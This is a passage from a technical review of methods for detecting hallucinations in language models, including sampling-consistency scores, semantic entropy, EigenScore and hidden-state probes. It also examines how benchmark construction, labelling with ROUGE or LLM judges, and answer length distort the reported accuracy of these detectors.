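They tested five ways of making the comparison. The most accurate used a judge, which received one sample as context and had to say whether that sample supported the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With N samples, the score for sentence i is the average:

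S(i) = (1/N) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)

Suppose the main answer contains the false sentence "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1908", and 16 of the 20 samples don't support it, so its score is 16/20, or 0.8. If 19 samples support a sentence about her birthplace, that sentence scores 0.05. The method can therefore point to the doubtful sentence in a long answer.

A second version replaces the judge with an entailment model. It drops the neutral probability and rescales the other two to add up to 1, which gives the chance of contradiction:

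P(contradiction) / [P(contradiction) + P(entailment)]

Rescaling can inflate the contradiction score when a sample doesn't mention the fact. If a sample leaves out Curie's birthplace, the scores might again be 0.04 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction. After rescaling, the contradiction score rises to 0.33, even though the sample gives little evidence for or against the sentence.

The version that needs the least compute only counts words. It finds the sentence's rarest word across the samples, so a year that appears in only one of them would stand out. Although it ignores meaning, it did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities on most of the study's measures.

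For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, most of them about people. Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences, counting a sentence as non-factual if any of its information was wrong. They judged 73% non-factual.

Manakul and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to loose. Random scores would get 73%, the base rate. The judge version reached 93.4%, the entailment version 92.5%, and the best score based on GPT-3's probabilities 87.5%. Picking out the accurate sentences was harder. Random scores would get 27%, and the judge version reached 67.1%.

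These results are good for a method that uses no outside evidence, but real evidence worked better. When the researchers replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the judge version's correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76, so a user can save money while losing little accuracy.

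### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also compares several answers, but it measures how much their meanings vary instead of checking one answer against the rest. Farquhar and colleagues set out the three-step method in *Nature*.

1. The generator answers the same question several times, usually ten.
2. The detector sorts the answers into clusters that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question.
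3. The detector computes the entropy of the clusters.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a vague answer can follow from a precise one. "Curie won in 1911" entails "Curie won in the twentieth century", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing cluster. If it finds no match, it starts a new cluster.

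With P(Cᵢ) as the probability of cluster i, the formula is:

SE = −[P(C₁) ln P(C₁) + P(C₂) ln P(C₂) + …]

The standard version calculates P(Cᵢ) by adding up the length-adjusted probabilities of the answers in each cluster, then rescaling the totals to sum to 1. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each cluster instead. It needs only the text of the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

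Suppose we ask a model ten times what year Curie won the chemistry prize. Seven answers give 1911, two give 1908 and one gives 1903.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 1908 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1903 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers.

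This score applies to the question as a whole, so a user who received 1911 and a user who received 1908 would both see 0.80. SelfCheckGPT scores each answer separately. If it compared each answer with the same ten samples, using a judge that makes no mistakes, 1911 would score 0.3 and 1908 would score 0.8.

The study in *Nature* tested the method with six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary arithmetic. The researchers withheld the background passages that come with some of these datasets because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. The models answered in single sentences, and GPT-3.5 judged whether two answers entailed each other. For each question, the researchers also generated one answer at low temperature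 and graded it by automated comparison with the dataset's reference answer, so the criterion was close to factual correctness.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed from token probabilities without clustering, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The two entropy methods use the same samples, so the gap between them is good evidence that grouping by meaning helps. Later comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy.

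Clustering can cause errors. For example, when LLaMA 2 was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes gave only the year, 1998, and sometimes the full date, 1 October 1998. The detector put these answers in separate clusters and wrongly predicted a confabulation, even though they agree. A looser clustering rule would fix this case but might merge answers whose differences matter to the user.

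Long answers need extra steps because two biographies of the same person rarely cover the same facts in the same order. Farquhar and colleagues split each GPT-4 biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the detector computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, the detector had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely true.

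### When every sample repeats the same error

Now suppose that the model has learned the wrong year, and all ten answers say that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1908. There is a single cluster with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0:

SE = −(1 × ln 1) = 0

Ten answers of 1911 also give 0. No threshold can separate the two cases, and drawing 100 answers instead of ten wouldn't help if the model kept repeating 1908. SelfCheckGPT also fails, because every sample supports the false sentence. Token probabilities may not reveal the error either, because a model that always writes 1908 must give that year a high probability.

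Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address consistent errors, but they argue that confabulations are a major part of the problem. Their benchmark counted every kind of wrong answer, and semantic entropy still beat the classifier trained on hidden states, which can in principle learn to recognise consistent errors too. This is reasonable evidence for their claim in the 2023 models they tested. It doesn't show what share of a newer model's errors are consistent, and that share limits how many errors any test of disagreement can find.

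A few samples can also miss real uncertainty. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten samples contain none of those answers. More samples reduce this risk but take more compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method and reports that the method needs 41% fewer generations, on average, for the same performance.

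Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, all the answers would normally be identical, so even a pure guess would have a semantic entropy of 0. If the temperature is too high, even answers the model has learned well start to vary. Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of methods based on agreement dropped significantly above a temperature of 1.

### EigenScore

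EigenScore measures the spread of several answers without an entailment model. Chen and colleagues represent each answer by the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer of the generator, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Answers with similar meanings should have similar lists.

For K answers, the detector calculates how strongly each pair of lists varies together and puts the results in a K × K covariance matrix, Σ. The score is:

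EigenScore = (1/K) × ln det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) × (ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ_K)

Here det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant (0.001) that keeps the logarithm finite. The λ values are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction. If all the answers mean nearly the same thing, one direction accounts for almost all the variation and the other eigenvalues are close to zero. Their logarithms are large negative numbers, so the score is low. Answers that differ in meaning produce a higher score.

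As a toy example, suppose that two answers each have a variance of 1. If their covariance is 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.991 and 0.011, and the score is (0.69 − 4.51)/2, or −1.91. If the covariance is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.101 and 0.901, and the score is about 0. The second pair gets the higher risk score because its answers have less in common.

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore with ten answers per question. They counted an answer as correct if a separate model rated it as very similar to the reference answer. On CoQA, a dataset of questions about a passage, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.804 with LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.687 for length-normalised entropy and 0.641 for perplexity. On TriviaQA, where most reference answers are one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore (0.836 against 0.827). Short answers leave little room for different wording, so comparing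 meanings helps less.

The researchers also tried to detect errors that a model repeats every time it answers. They suspected that extreme values in the hidden states make a model overconfident, so they capped the top and bottom 0.2% of values during generation. On CoQA, this raised EigenScore's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.804. The gain is small, and it doesn't show that capping makes these repeated errors detectable.

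### Probes trained on true and false statements

A probe needs only one answer and reads the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.

For their method, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of these from tables of facts. For example, one true statement is "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and taking the number from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

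The researchers run a statement through a language model and record the model's hidden state at the final word, a list h of 4,096 numbers. A small neural network passes h through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a probability that the statement is true. For each wrong prediction, training adjusts the small network's weights, but not the language model's, to bring the output closer to the label. One minus the output can serve as the risk score.

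Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not just memorised facts about one subject. Half the statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They tried five layers from the middle to the end of each model. The best layer was the 16th of 32 for LLaMA 2-7B, with 83% accuracy, and the 20th for OPT-6.7b, with 71%.

Accuracy dropped on the 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written itself. The probe on the 20th layer was right only 60% of the time, and the probe on the 28th layer was now the most accurate, at 64%. Using some of these statements to choose a better threshold raised the 28th layer's accuracy to 71%. Statements written by a model are less tidy than ones built from a table. For example, "Brink is a river" is false as a claim about a named river, although a brink can be a riverbank. These results are a better guide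 to how the probe would perform on real answers, because this test is closer to ordinary use.

A probe of this kind might catch an error that every sample repeats, because it doesn't measure disagreement. In one small set of sentences, OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" the highest probability, but SAPLMA gave it only a 3% chance of being true. This is encouraging, though many texts also say that the claim is false. If nearly all of a model's training text gave 1908 for Curie's prize, the model's hidden state for that date might look just like the one for a true date, and the probe would then miss the error.

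Studies that use the name SAPLMA may not run the same detector. *LUMOS* (2026) tests every layer on held-out data and uses the final token's hidden state from the best one. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes SAPLMA as averaging over all tokens, which the original does not do. The choice of tokens matters more in long answers, where the hidden state at the end of a sentence also carries information about earlier sentences. Azaria and Mitchell processed each statement separately and suggest that longer answers might require subtracting the hidden state recorded after the previous statement.

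### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of whether an answer is true. The detector then doesn't need ten extra answers each time someone uses it, and nobody has to label answers as correct or incorrect.

For each training question, the model writes a main answer, and the researchers store one of its hidden states. The model then writes ten more answers at temperature 1, from which the researchers compute the discrete semantic entropy. They mark each value as high or low, choosing the cutoff that keeps the values within each group as close as possible to the group's average. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies the hidden state h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a probability:

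P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Once trained, the probe needs only one hidden state. Kossen and colleagues tried taking it from the last token of the generated answer and from the last token of the question. At the end of the question the model hasn't written anything yet, so the probe is making a forecast rather than detecting hallucinations after generation. The forecast was only slightly worse at predicting entropy. Hidden states from middle and later layers generally worked best.

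One experiment supports the idea that these probes pick up uncertainty. Adding a helpful passage to TriviaQA questions raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. But semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes consistently, and so does a probe trained to predict it, because a question that gets the same wrong answer ten times is labeled "low entropy" in training.

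Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with probes trained to predict whether each answer was correct. The two kinds performed similarly on the datasets they were trained on. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the model and answer length. They performed worse than the methods that generate ten more answers.

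In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they trained and tested on the same dataset. SAPLMA had a higher AUROC than the semantic entropy probe in nine of 12 combinations of model and dataset. With Gemma-2 on the HaluEval dataset, SAPLMA scored 0.81 and the semantic entropy probe 0.64. Their own detector, which tracks how hidden states change between layers, beat both in most cases. Correctness labels therefore seem worth collecting if future questions will resemble the training questions, while semantic entropy may be a safer target if they won't.

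### What each method needs

The table gives the number of answers that the main studies used. "Extra" means in addition to the answer under examination.

| Method | Answers generated | Access to the generator | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No extra answers | Text | None |
| Perplexity | No extra answers | Token probabilities | None |
| Length-normalised entropy | 10 | Token probabilities | None |
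| SelfCheckGPT | 20 extra | Text | None |
| Semantic entropy | 10 extra | Token probabilities, or text for the discrete version | None |
| EigenScore | 10 | Hidden states | None |
| SAPLMA | No extra answers | Hidden states | Statements labelled true or false |
| Semantic entropy probe | No extra answers in use; 10 extra per training question | Hidden states | Entropy labels computed from samples; no correctness labels |

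Methods that need no training data still need a threshold to flag answers. Choosing a good one usually takes some labelled examples from the intended use.

The methods that draw new samples also need the original prompt and the same generator. A teacher who has only a finished essay can't run SelfCheckGPT on it properly, because the teacher can't find out what else the model would have written. The teacher could compute probabilities with a different model, but Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA's probabilities were considerably worse than GPT-3's at ranking passages that GPT-3 had written.

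Comparing the sampled answers also takes more computation than their number suggests. The passages in the SelfCheckGPT study had about eight sentences each, so checking every sentence in a passage against 20 samples takes about 160 calls to a judge. Semantic entropy can need up to 90 entailment checks for ten short answers, if all ten differ and the software tests both directions each time. A probe adds almost no computation once the model has written an answer, but its operator needs access to the hidden states. Li and colleagues found that this access raises the best accuracy a detector can reach but doesn't guarantee a reliable improvement.

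## How accurate are detectors, and how far can the benchmarks be trusted?

Published scores for hallucination detectors range from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Some of that range reflects real differences between detectors, but much of it comes from the benchmarks. A detection benchmark needs answers, labels that mark which ones are hallucinated, and a rule for comparing a detector's output with the labels. Researchers make different choices about each of these, starting with how they obtain the hallucinated answers.

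### How the main benchmarks obtain their errors

HaluEval, a benchmark released in 2023, gets most of its errors by prompting ChatGPT to write them. The instruction, quoted in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), was to "write a hallucinated answer that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". Any answer written under that instruction counts as hallucinated, so nobody has to search for errors. This allowed the question-answering part of HaluEval to grow to 20,000 examples, half of them hallucinated.

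Labels can be wrong when a benchmark gets its hallucinations by telling a model to produce them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may fail and write something true. An answer labelled correct may also contain an error that nobody asked for.

RAGTruth uses errors that models made while trying to answer properly. In its question-answering part, six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, answered web-search questions from supplied passages. Human annotators then marked the words that the passages did not support, so the criterion is faithfulness. They labeled each marked span as a conflict with the source or "baseless information", and as evident or subtle. Given the earlier Curie source, the year 1908 would be a conflict, and a remark that she celebrated the prize in Warsaw would be baseless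 even if true. About 29% of the answers contain a hallucination.

TruthfulQA uses open questions to test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and it judges answers on factual correctness. Methods that look for disagreement between samples should work particularly poorly here, because a model may repeat the same misconception in every sample.

AuthenHallu uses conversations that people had with chatbots for their own reasons. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher took them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, removed unsafe ones, and grouped the rest by topic. They dropped topics dominated by stories or code, which are hard to mark as true or false. They picked 400 of the remaining 25,600 conversations, in proportion to the size of each topic, which gave 800 answers from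 25 models.

The annotators counted an answer as hallucinated if it conflicted with the facts, with the user's request, or with the context, including the answer's own earlier steps. This definition is broader than most. In one example, an answer conflicts with the request because it describes a drug when the user asked how to make it.

By this criterion, 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) were hallucinated. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the request and nine with the context. The rate reached 60% both in conversations about mathematics and number problems and in those about dates and calendars. The answers came from 2023 chatbots, and the questions were fairly typical because the researchers chose the conversations closest to the centre of each topic.

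Even trained annotators found these answers hard to label. Three of them labelled the first 200 conversations independently and reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591. (Fleiss's kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers.) One annotator labelled the other 200 conversations alone.

### Judges on real conversations

Ren and colleagues then asked six open models to find the hallucinations. Each model saw one question, one answer and a definition of hallucination, but no evidence or worked examples. The false-positive rates below follow from the paper's precision and recall figures and its count of 251 hallucinated answers. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

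| Judge | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 62% | 8% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 57% | 16% | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 54% | 19% | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50% | 54% | 19% | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 54% | 28% | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 65% | 63% | 17% | 0.64 |

A program that flagged all 800 answers would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 31.4% and an F1 of 0.48. Mistral-7B had a lower F1 than that, and three other judges had only slightly higher ones. Qwen-3-32B was clearly better, but it still missed more than a third of the hallucinations. If hallucinations made up 10% of answers instead of 31%, and Qwen-3-32B's error rates stayed the same, only about 30% of its flags would be correct.

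These scores should probably be compared with human performance, since nobody labels this material perfectly. Ren and colleagues scored the annotators against each other and found an average F1 of 0.738. The best judge's score looks better next to that figure, although the two come from different sets of conversations.

Majority voting did not help. The best of the three combinations of judges reached an F1 of 0.63, slightly below Qwen-3-32B alone, which suggests that the judges made many of the same mistakes. Showing a judge the first exchange before it assessed the second raised Qwen-3-32B's F1 by less than half a point and lowered F1 for the other five judges.

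### The same detectors on induced and natural errors

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether errors a model is told to make resemble natural ones by running the same detectors on HaluEval, RAGTruth and their own benchmark, TRIVIA+. If the two kinds were similar, a detector would do about equally well on both.

TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers to questions with a source text attached. The sources average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Three models wrote the answers, and up to six people labelled the sentences in each answer for faithfulness. The length of the sources made labelling difficult. In training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

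Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Mistral-7B, to detect hallucinations, using labelled examples from each benchmark. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 0.825, 0.617 and 0.694 respectively. They conclude that induced hallucinations are easier to detect and make a misleading benchmark.

That conclusion is right about the fine-tuned model, but F1 exaggerates the difference for the judge. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, while the published figures imply that only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers were. Precision, and therefore F1, falls when hallucinations are rarer, so recall and the false-positive rate allow a fairer comparison. The paper reports recall, and the false-positive rate can be calculated from it together with the precision and accuracy figures. Each cell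 gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 87%, 24% | 86%, 20% | 82%, 29% |
| SelfCheckGPT (using Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 86%, 12% | 92%, 73% | 73%, 23% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 99%, 0.1% | 70%, 9% | 77%, 30% |

The judge did about as well on RAGTruth's natural errors as on HaluEval's induced ones. The fine-tuned model made almost no mistakes on HaluEval but missed 30% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth. It had probably learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes when told to make something up, which doesn't help detect errors a model makes without being told to. Natural benchmarks, including RAGTruth, can also contain accidental patterns that a trained detector learns.

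On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT flagged 73% of the good answers as hallucinated, so its high recall there means little. The researchers had chosen the threshold that gave the highest F1, which can make a weak detector flag nearly everything when the dataset has few hallucinations.

Long sources made detection harder in TRIVIA+. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. RAGTruth can't be used to measure this drop because its longest source has only about 2,800 characters.

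### OpenHalDet's comparison of 16 detectors

Detection papers usually use different models, prompts and datasets, so their scores are hard to compare. Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet, published in June 2026, to test 16 detectors with the same procedure.

Eight of the benchmark's 17 datasets test question answering, including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the HaluEval questions. The others cover answers based on retrieved documents (RAGTruth), summarisation, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. Four open models generated the answers: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each input, the model generated one main answer and five more at temperature 1, and every detector used the same texts.

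GPT-4o-mini labelled each main answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention by comparing it with the reference answers. Li and colleagues excluded the abstentions. RAGTruth's human labels no longer applied because the four generators had written new answers. The criterion is agreement with a truthful response, so any wrong solution in mathematics or code counts as a hallucination.

The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B. For SelfCheckGPT, it uses the version with an entailment model. MIND, a 2024 detector, trains a classifier on hidden states recorded while the model writes, without hand-labelled answers. The last row is the unweighted average across all 17 datasets.

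| Task | Stated confidence | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Retrieved documents | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Summarisation | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
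| Code | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Tool use | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| All datasets | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

MIND does best on four of the eight tasks, but perplexity, which takes almost no compute, beats it on multilingual reading, and SelfCheckGPT is well ahead on summarisation. An overall AUROC of 0.75 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but too low to justify withholding answers automatically.

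Li and colleagues also averaged the detectors by the access they require. For Llama-3.2-3B, text-only methods averaged 0.661, probability methods 0.665 and hidden-state methods 0.659. These averages combine good and bad designs, so they don't show that hidden states add nothing. Among the hidden-state methods, MIND averaged 0.755, while CCS, which looks for a truth-related direction in pairs of hidden states, averaged only 0.567. The best text-only method, a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares answers by word similarity, averaged 0.693. The best hidden-state detectors therefore have a clear lead, and it holds across generators, with MIND averaging between 0.74 and 0.76 over the 17 datasets for all four.

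Some of SAPLMA's lead comes from the test design. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so SAPLMA was trained on answers very similar to the test answers. It was also trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels, and if those labels contain systematic mistakes, a trained probe can learn to reproduce them and be scored as correct.

Semantic entropy did worse than in the *Nature* study, where its AUROC averaged 0.790. The two tests differ in their generators, labels, tasks and number of samples, so the drop has several possible causes. The method itself is probably weaker on mathematics, because an entailment model may put two correct solutions in separate clusters when they reach the same result by different steps.

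Scores close to 0.50 call for some caution. A detector with no useful signal should score just below 0.50 about as often as just above it, yet none of the task scores that Li and colleagues report is below 0.50. One possible explanation is that the evaluation reversed a score's direction whenever that improved the result, which a user who doesn't know the right direction in advance couldn't do.

Detectors with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in speed. Li and colleagues measured how long each one took to process 100 answers, including the time to generate samples and extract signals. Methods that need repeated answers were consistently the slowest. The extra samples helped little in question answering but more in reasoning and code.

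All four main generators are small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also ran selected tests on Llama-3.3-70B, and they limit their claims to the models they tested.

### Labels based on word overlap

OpenHalDet uses a language model to label answers. Many earlier studies instead measured word overlap with a reference answer, which has distorted some well-known results. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) examined ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap measure ROUGE, which was designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is that sequence's share of the answer, recall is its share of the reference, and the score is their harmonic mean (F1). A common rule labels an answer as hallucinated if its score is below 0.3.

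One question in the paper is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its 12 words matches the reference, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the score is 0.15, and the rule labels this correct answer as hallucinated. Another question is how many episodes a television season had. The model answers "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes". The score is 0.5, so the rule accepts the wrong answer.

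The first error follows directly from the formula. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

This falls below 0.3 once an answer reaches six words, so every correct answer of that length or longer counts as a hallucination. Any detector whose score rises with length will therefore appear to work.

Janiak and colleagues measured the effect using answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to more than 11,000 questions from three datasets. They labelled each answer with both ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini, which was given the reference answer and judged whether the model's answer was factually correct. On one dataset, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% under the ROUGE labels and 39.0% under GPT-4o-mini's.

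Some detectors scored far lower under the judge's labels. On the same dataset, NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), perplexity's AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The 45.9% drop given in the abstract is this difference divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%. EigenScore fell from 0.873 to 0.669 and semantic entropy from 0.836 to 0.729.

The distortion varied by model and detector. For Llama, perplexity's average over the three datasets barely changed, and length-normalised entropy rose from 0.547 to 0.617. Mistral's answers were probably longer, which would give ROUGE more chances to fail. Old results are therefore hard to correct, because no single adjustment applies to all of them.

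Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to find out which labels were better. ROUGE and the judge each caught 95.7% of the answers they considered wrong. Only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinated really were, compared with 73.6% for the judge. Janiak and colleagues chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these percentages show which method to prefer but not how accurate either is on ordinary answers.

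### Labels from a judge

Using a language model to label a benchmark can also inflate detectors' scores, especially when the detector is itself a language model judge. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues had a model label the TRIVIA+ answers, and it agreed with the human labels 74.9% of the time. They then tested a judge that used the same prompt with three examples added, and its F1 was 0.929 against the model's labels but 0.692 against the human ones. The two judges made the same mistakes, which counted as correct detections under the model's labels. SelfCheckGPT gained less, scoring 0.763 against the model's labels and 0.675 against the human ones.

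This problem affects OpenHalDet less because GPT-4o-mini had reference answers to compare with, and most of the 16 detectors aren't judges. But the labels still depend partly on how the labeller's prompt defines a hallucination.

### Answer length as a detector

Janiak and colleagues also tested a detector that measured only answer length. On NQ-Open, counting the tokens in Mistral's answers gave an AUROC of 0.934 under ROUGE labels, higher than any of the real detectors. Under the judge's labels, the AUROC fell to 0.634.

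Answer length remained competitive as a detector under the better labels when the generator was given examples of short answers. The researchers used the average length of ten sampled answers to each question as a risk score. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three datasets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
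| Length-normalised entropy | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Length beat everything except semantic entropy for Mistral, but narrowly came last for Llama. EigenScore seems to depend heavily on length, with correlations of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Semantic entropy's correlations were lower, at 0.44 and 0.63.

Hallucinated answers really were longer in these datasets. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds material to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. Length can therefore help detect hallucinations in answers to short factual questions, but it is unreliable because an operator who asks for detailed answers makes correct answers longer too. In a separate test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content, and the AUROC under ROUGE labels on NQ-Open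 rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Testing a detector on answers of similar length helps show whether it relies on length alone. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports this check for a detector that reads a model's internal states and for an external judge, with outputs divided into four groups by number of characters. Within the groups, the internal detector's AUROC ranged from 0.955 to 0.980, and the judge's from 0.894 to 0.968. Neither could have achieved this from length alone. On the longest tenth of outputs, the scores fell to 0.865 and 0.803, but that group had only 31 examples. More studies should include this check, since it needs no new data.

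### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

The generation prompt also affected the scores in *The Illusion of Progress*. The zero-shot prompt was an instruction to answer the question "as briefly as possible". The few-shot prompt added five examples with very short answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France.

With the examples, ROUGE's labels were closer to the judge's. Mistral's measured accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 7.8% to 20.9% under ROUGE but fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%, under the judge's labels. The ROUGE figure rose because the model's answers moved closer to the format of the references and fewer correct ones were marked wrong, not because the model became more accurate.

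The detectors also did better under the judge's labels. These are the AUROC averages over the three datasets.

| Detector | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| EigenScore | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

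Length-normalised entropy gained 0.14 for Llama, more than the gap between the best and worst detectors in the few-shot column. Whether this method looks worth using could therefore depend on which of the two prompts a paper tested. Semantic entropy changed least, probably because it groups answers by meaning.

Refusals may explain part of the improvement in hallucination detection when prompts include examples. Janiak and colleagues counted a refusal as a hallucination. On NQ-Open, Llama refused 139 questions with the zero-shot prompt and 692 with the few-shot prompt, so refusals rose from about 7% to about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinated. If stock phrases such as "I don't have enough information" are easy to tell apart from short factual answers, a detector can score higher without getting any better at finding false claims. OpenHalDet avoids this problem by leaving abstentions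 out.

The experiment also can't separate changes in the answers from changes in the signals that the detectors use. When a dataset supplies a passage containing the answer, the detector's signal may also partly reflect whether the model copied from the passage.

### Why a score belongs to one benchmark

Belikova and Rykov's *Mycelium*, published in October 2026, offers a general explanation for these discrepancies. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, and they write it as a function of both:

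S(d; B) = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ) over the examples in B

Detector d receives an input x, an answer y and evidence E. The function Π converts its output into the benchmark's format, for instance by applying a threshold or combining claim verdicts into one label. The metric μ compares the result with the label ℓ. Changing the examples, the labels, the conversion or the metric can change the score S even if the detector stays the same.

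A benchmark's examples depend on how the errors arose. Belikova and Rykov classify RAGTruth as natural and HaluEval as synthetic, and place some benchmarks, such as PsiloQA, in between. In PsiloQA, the model must answer questions without the passage it needs, so it makes real errors under conditions that encourage them. Such a benchmark is good for stress tests, but it overrepresents the kinds of errors its conditions provoke.

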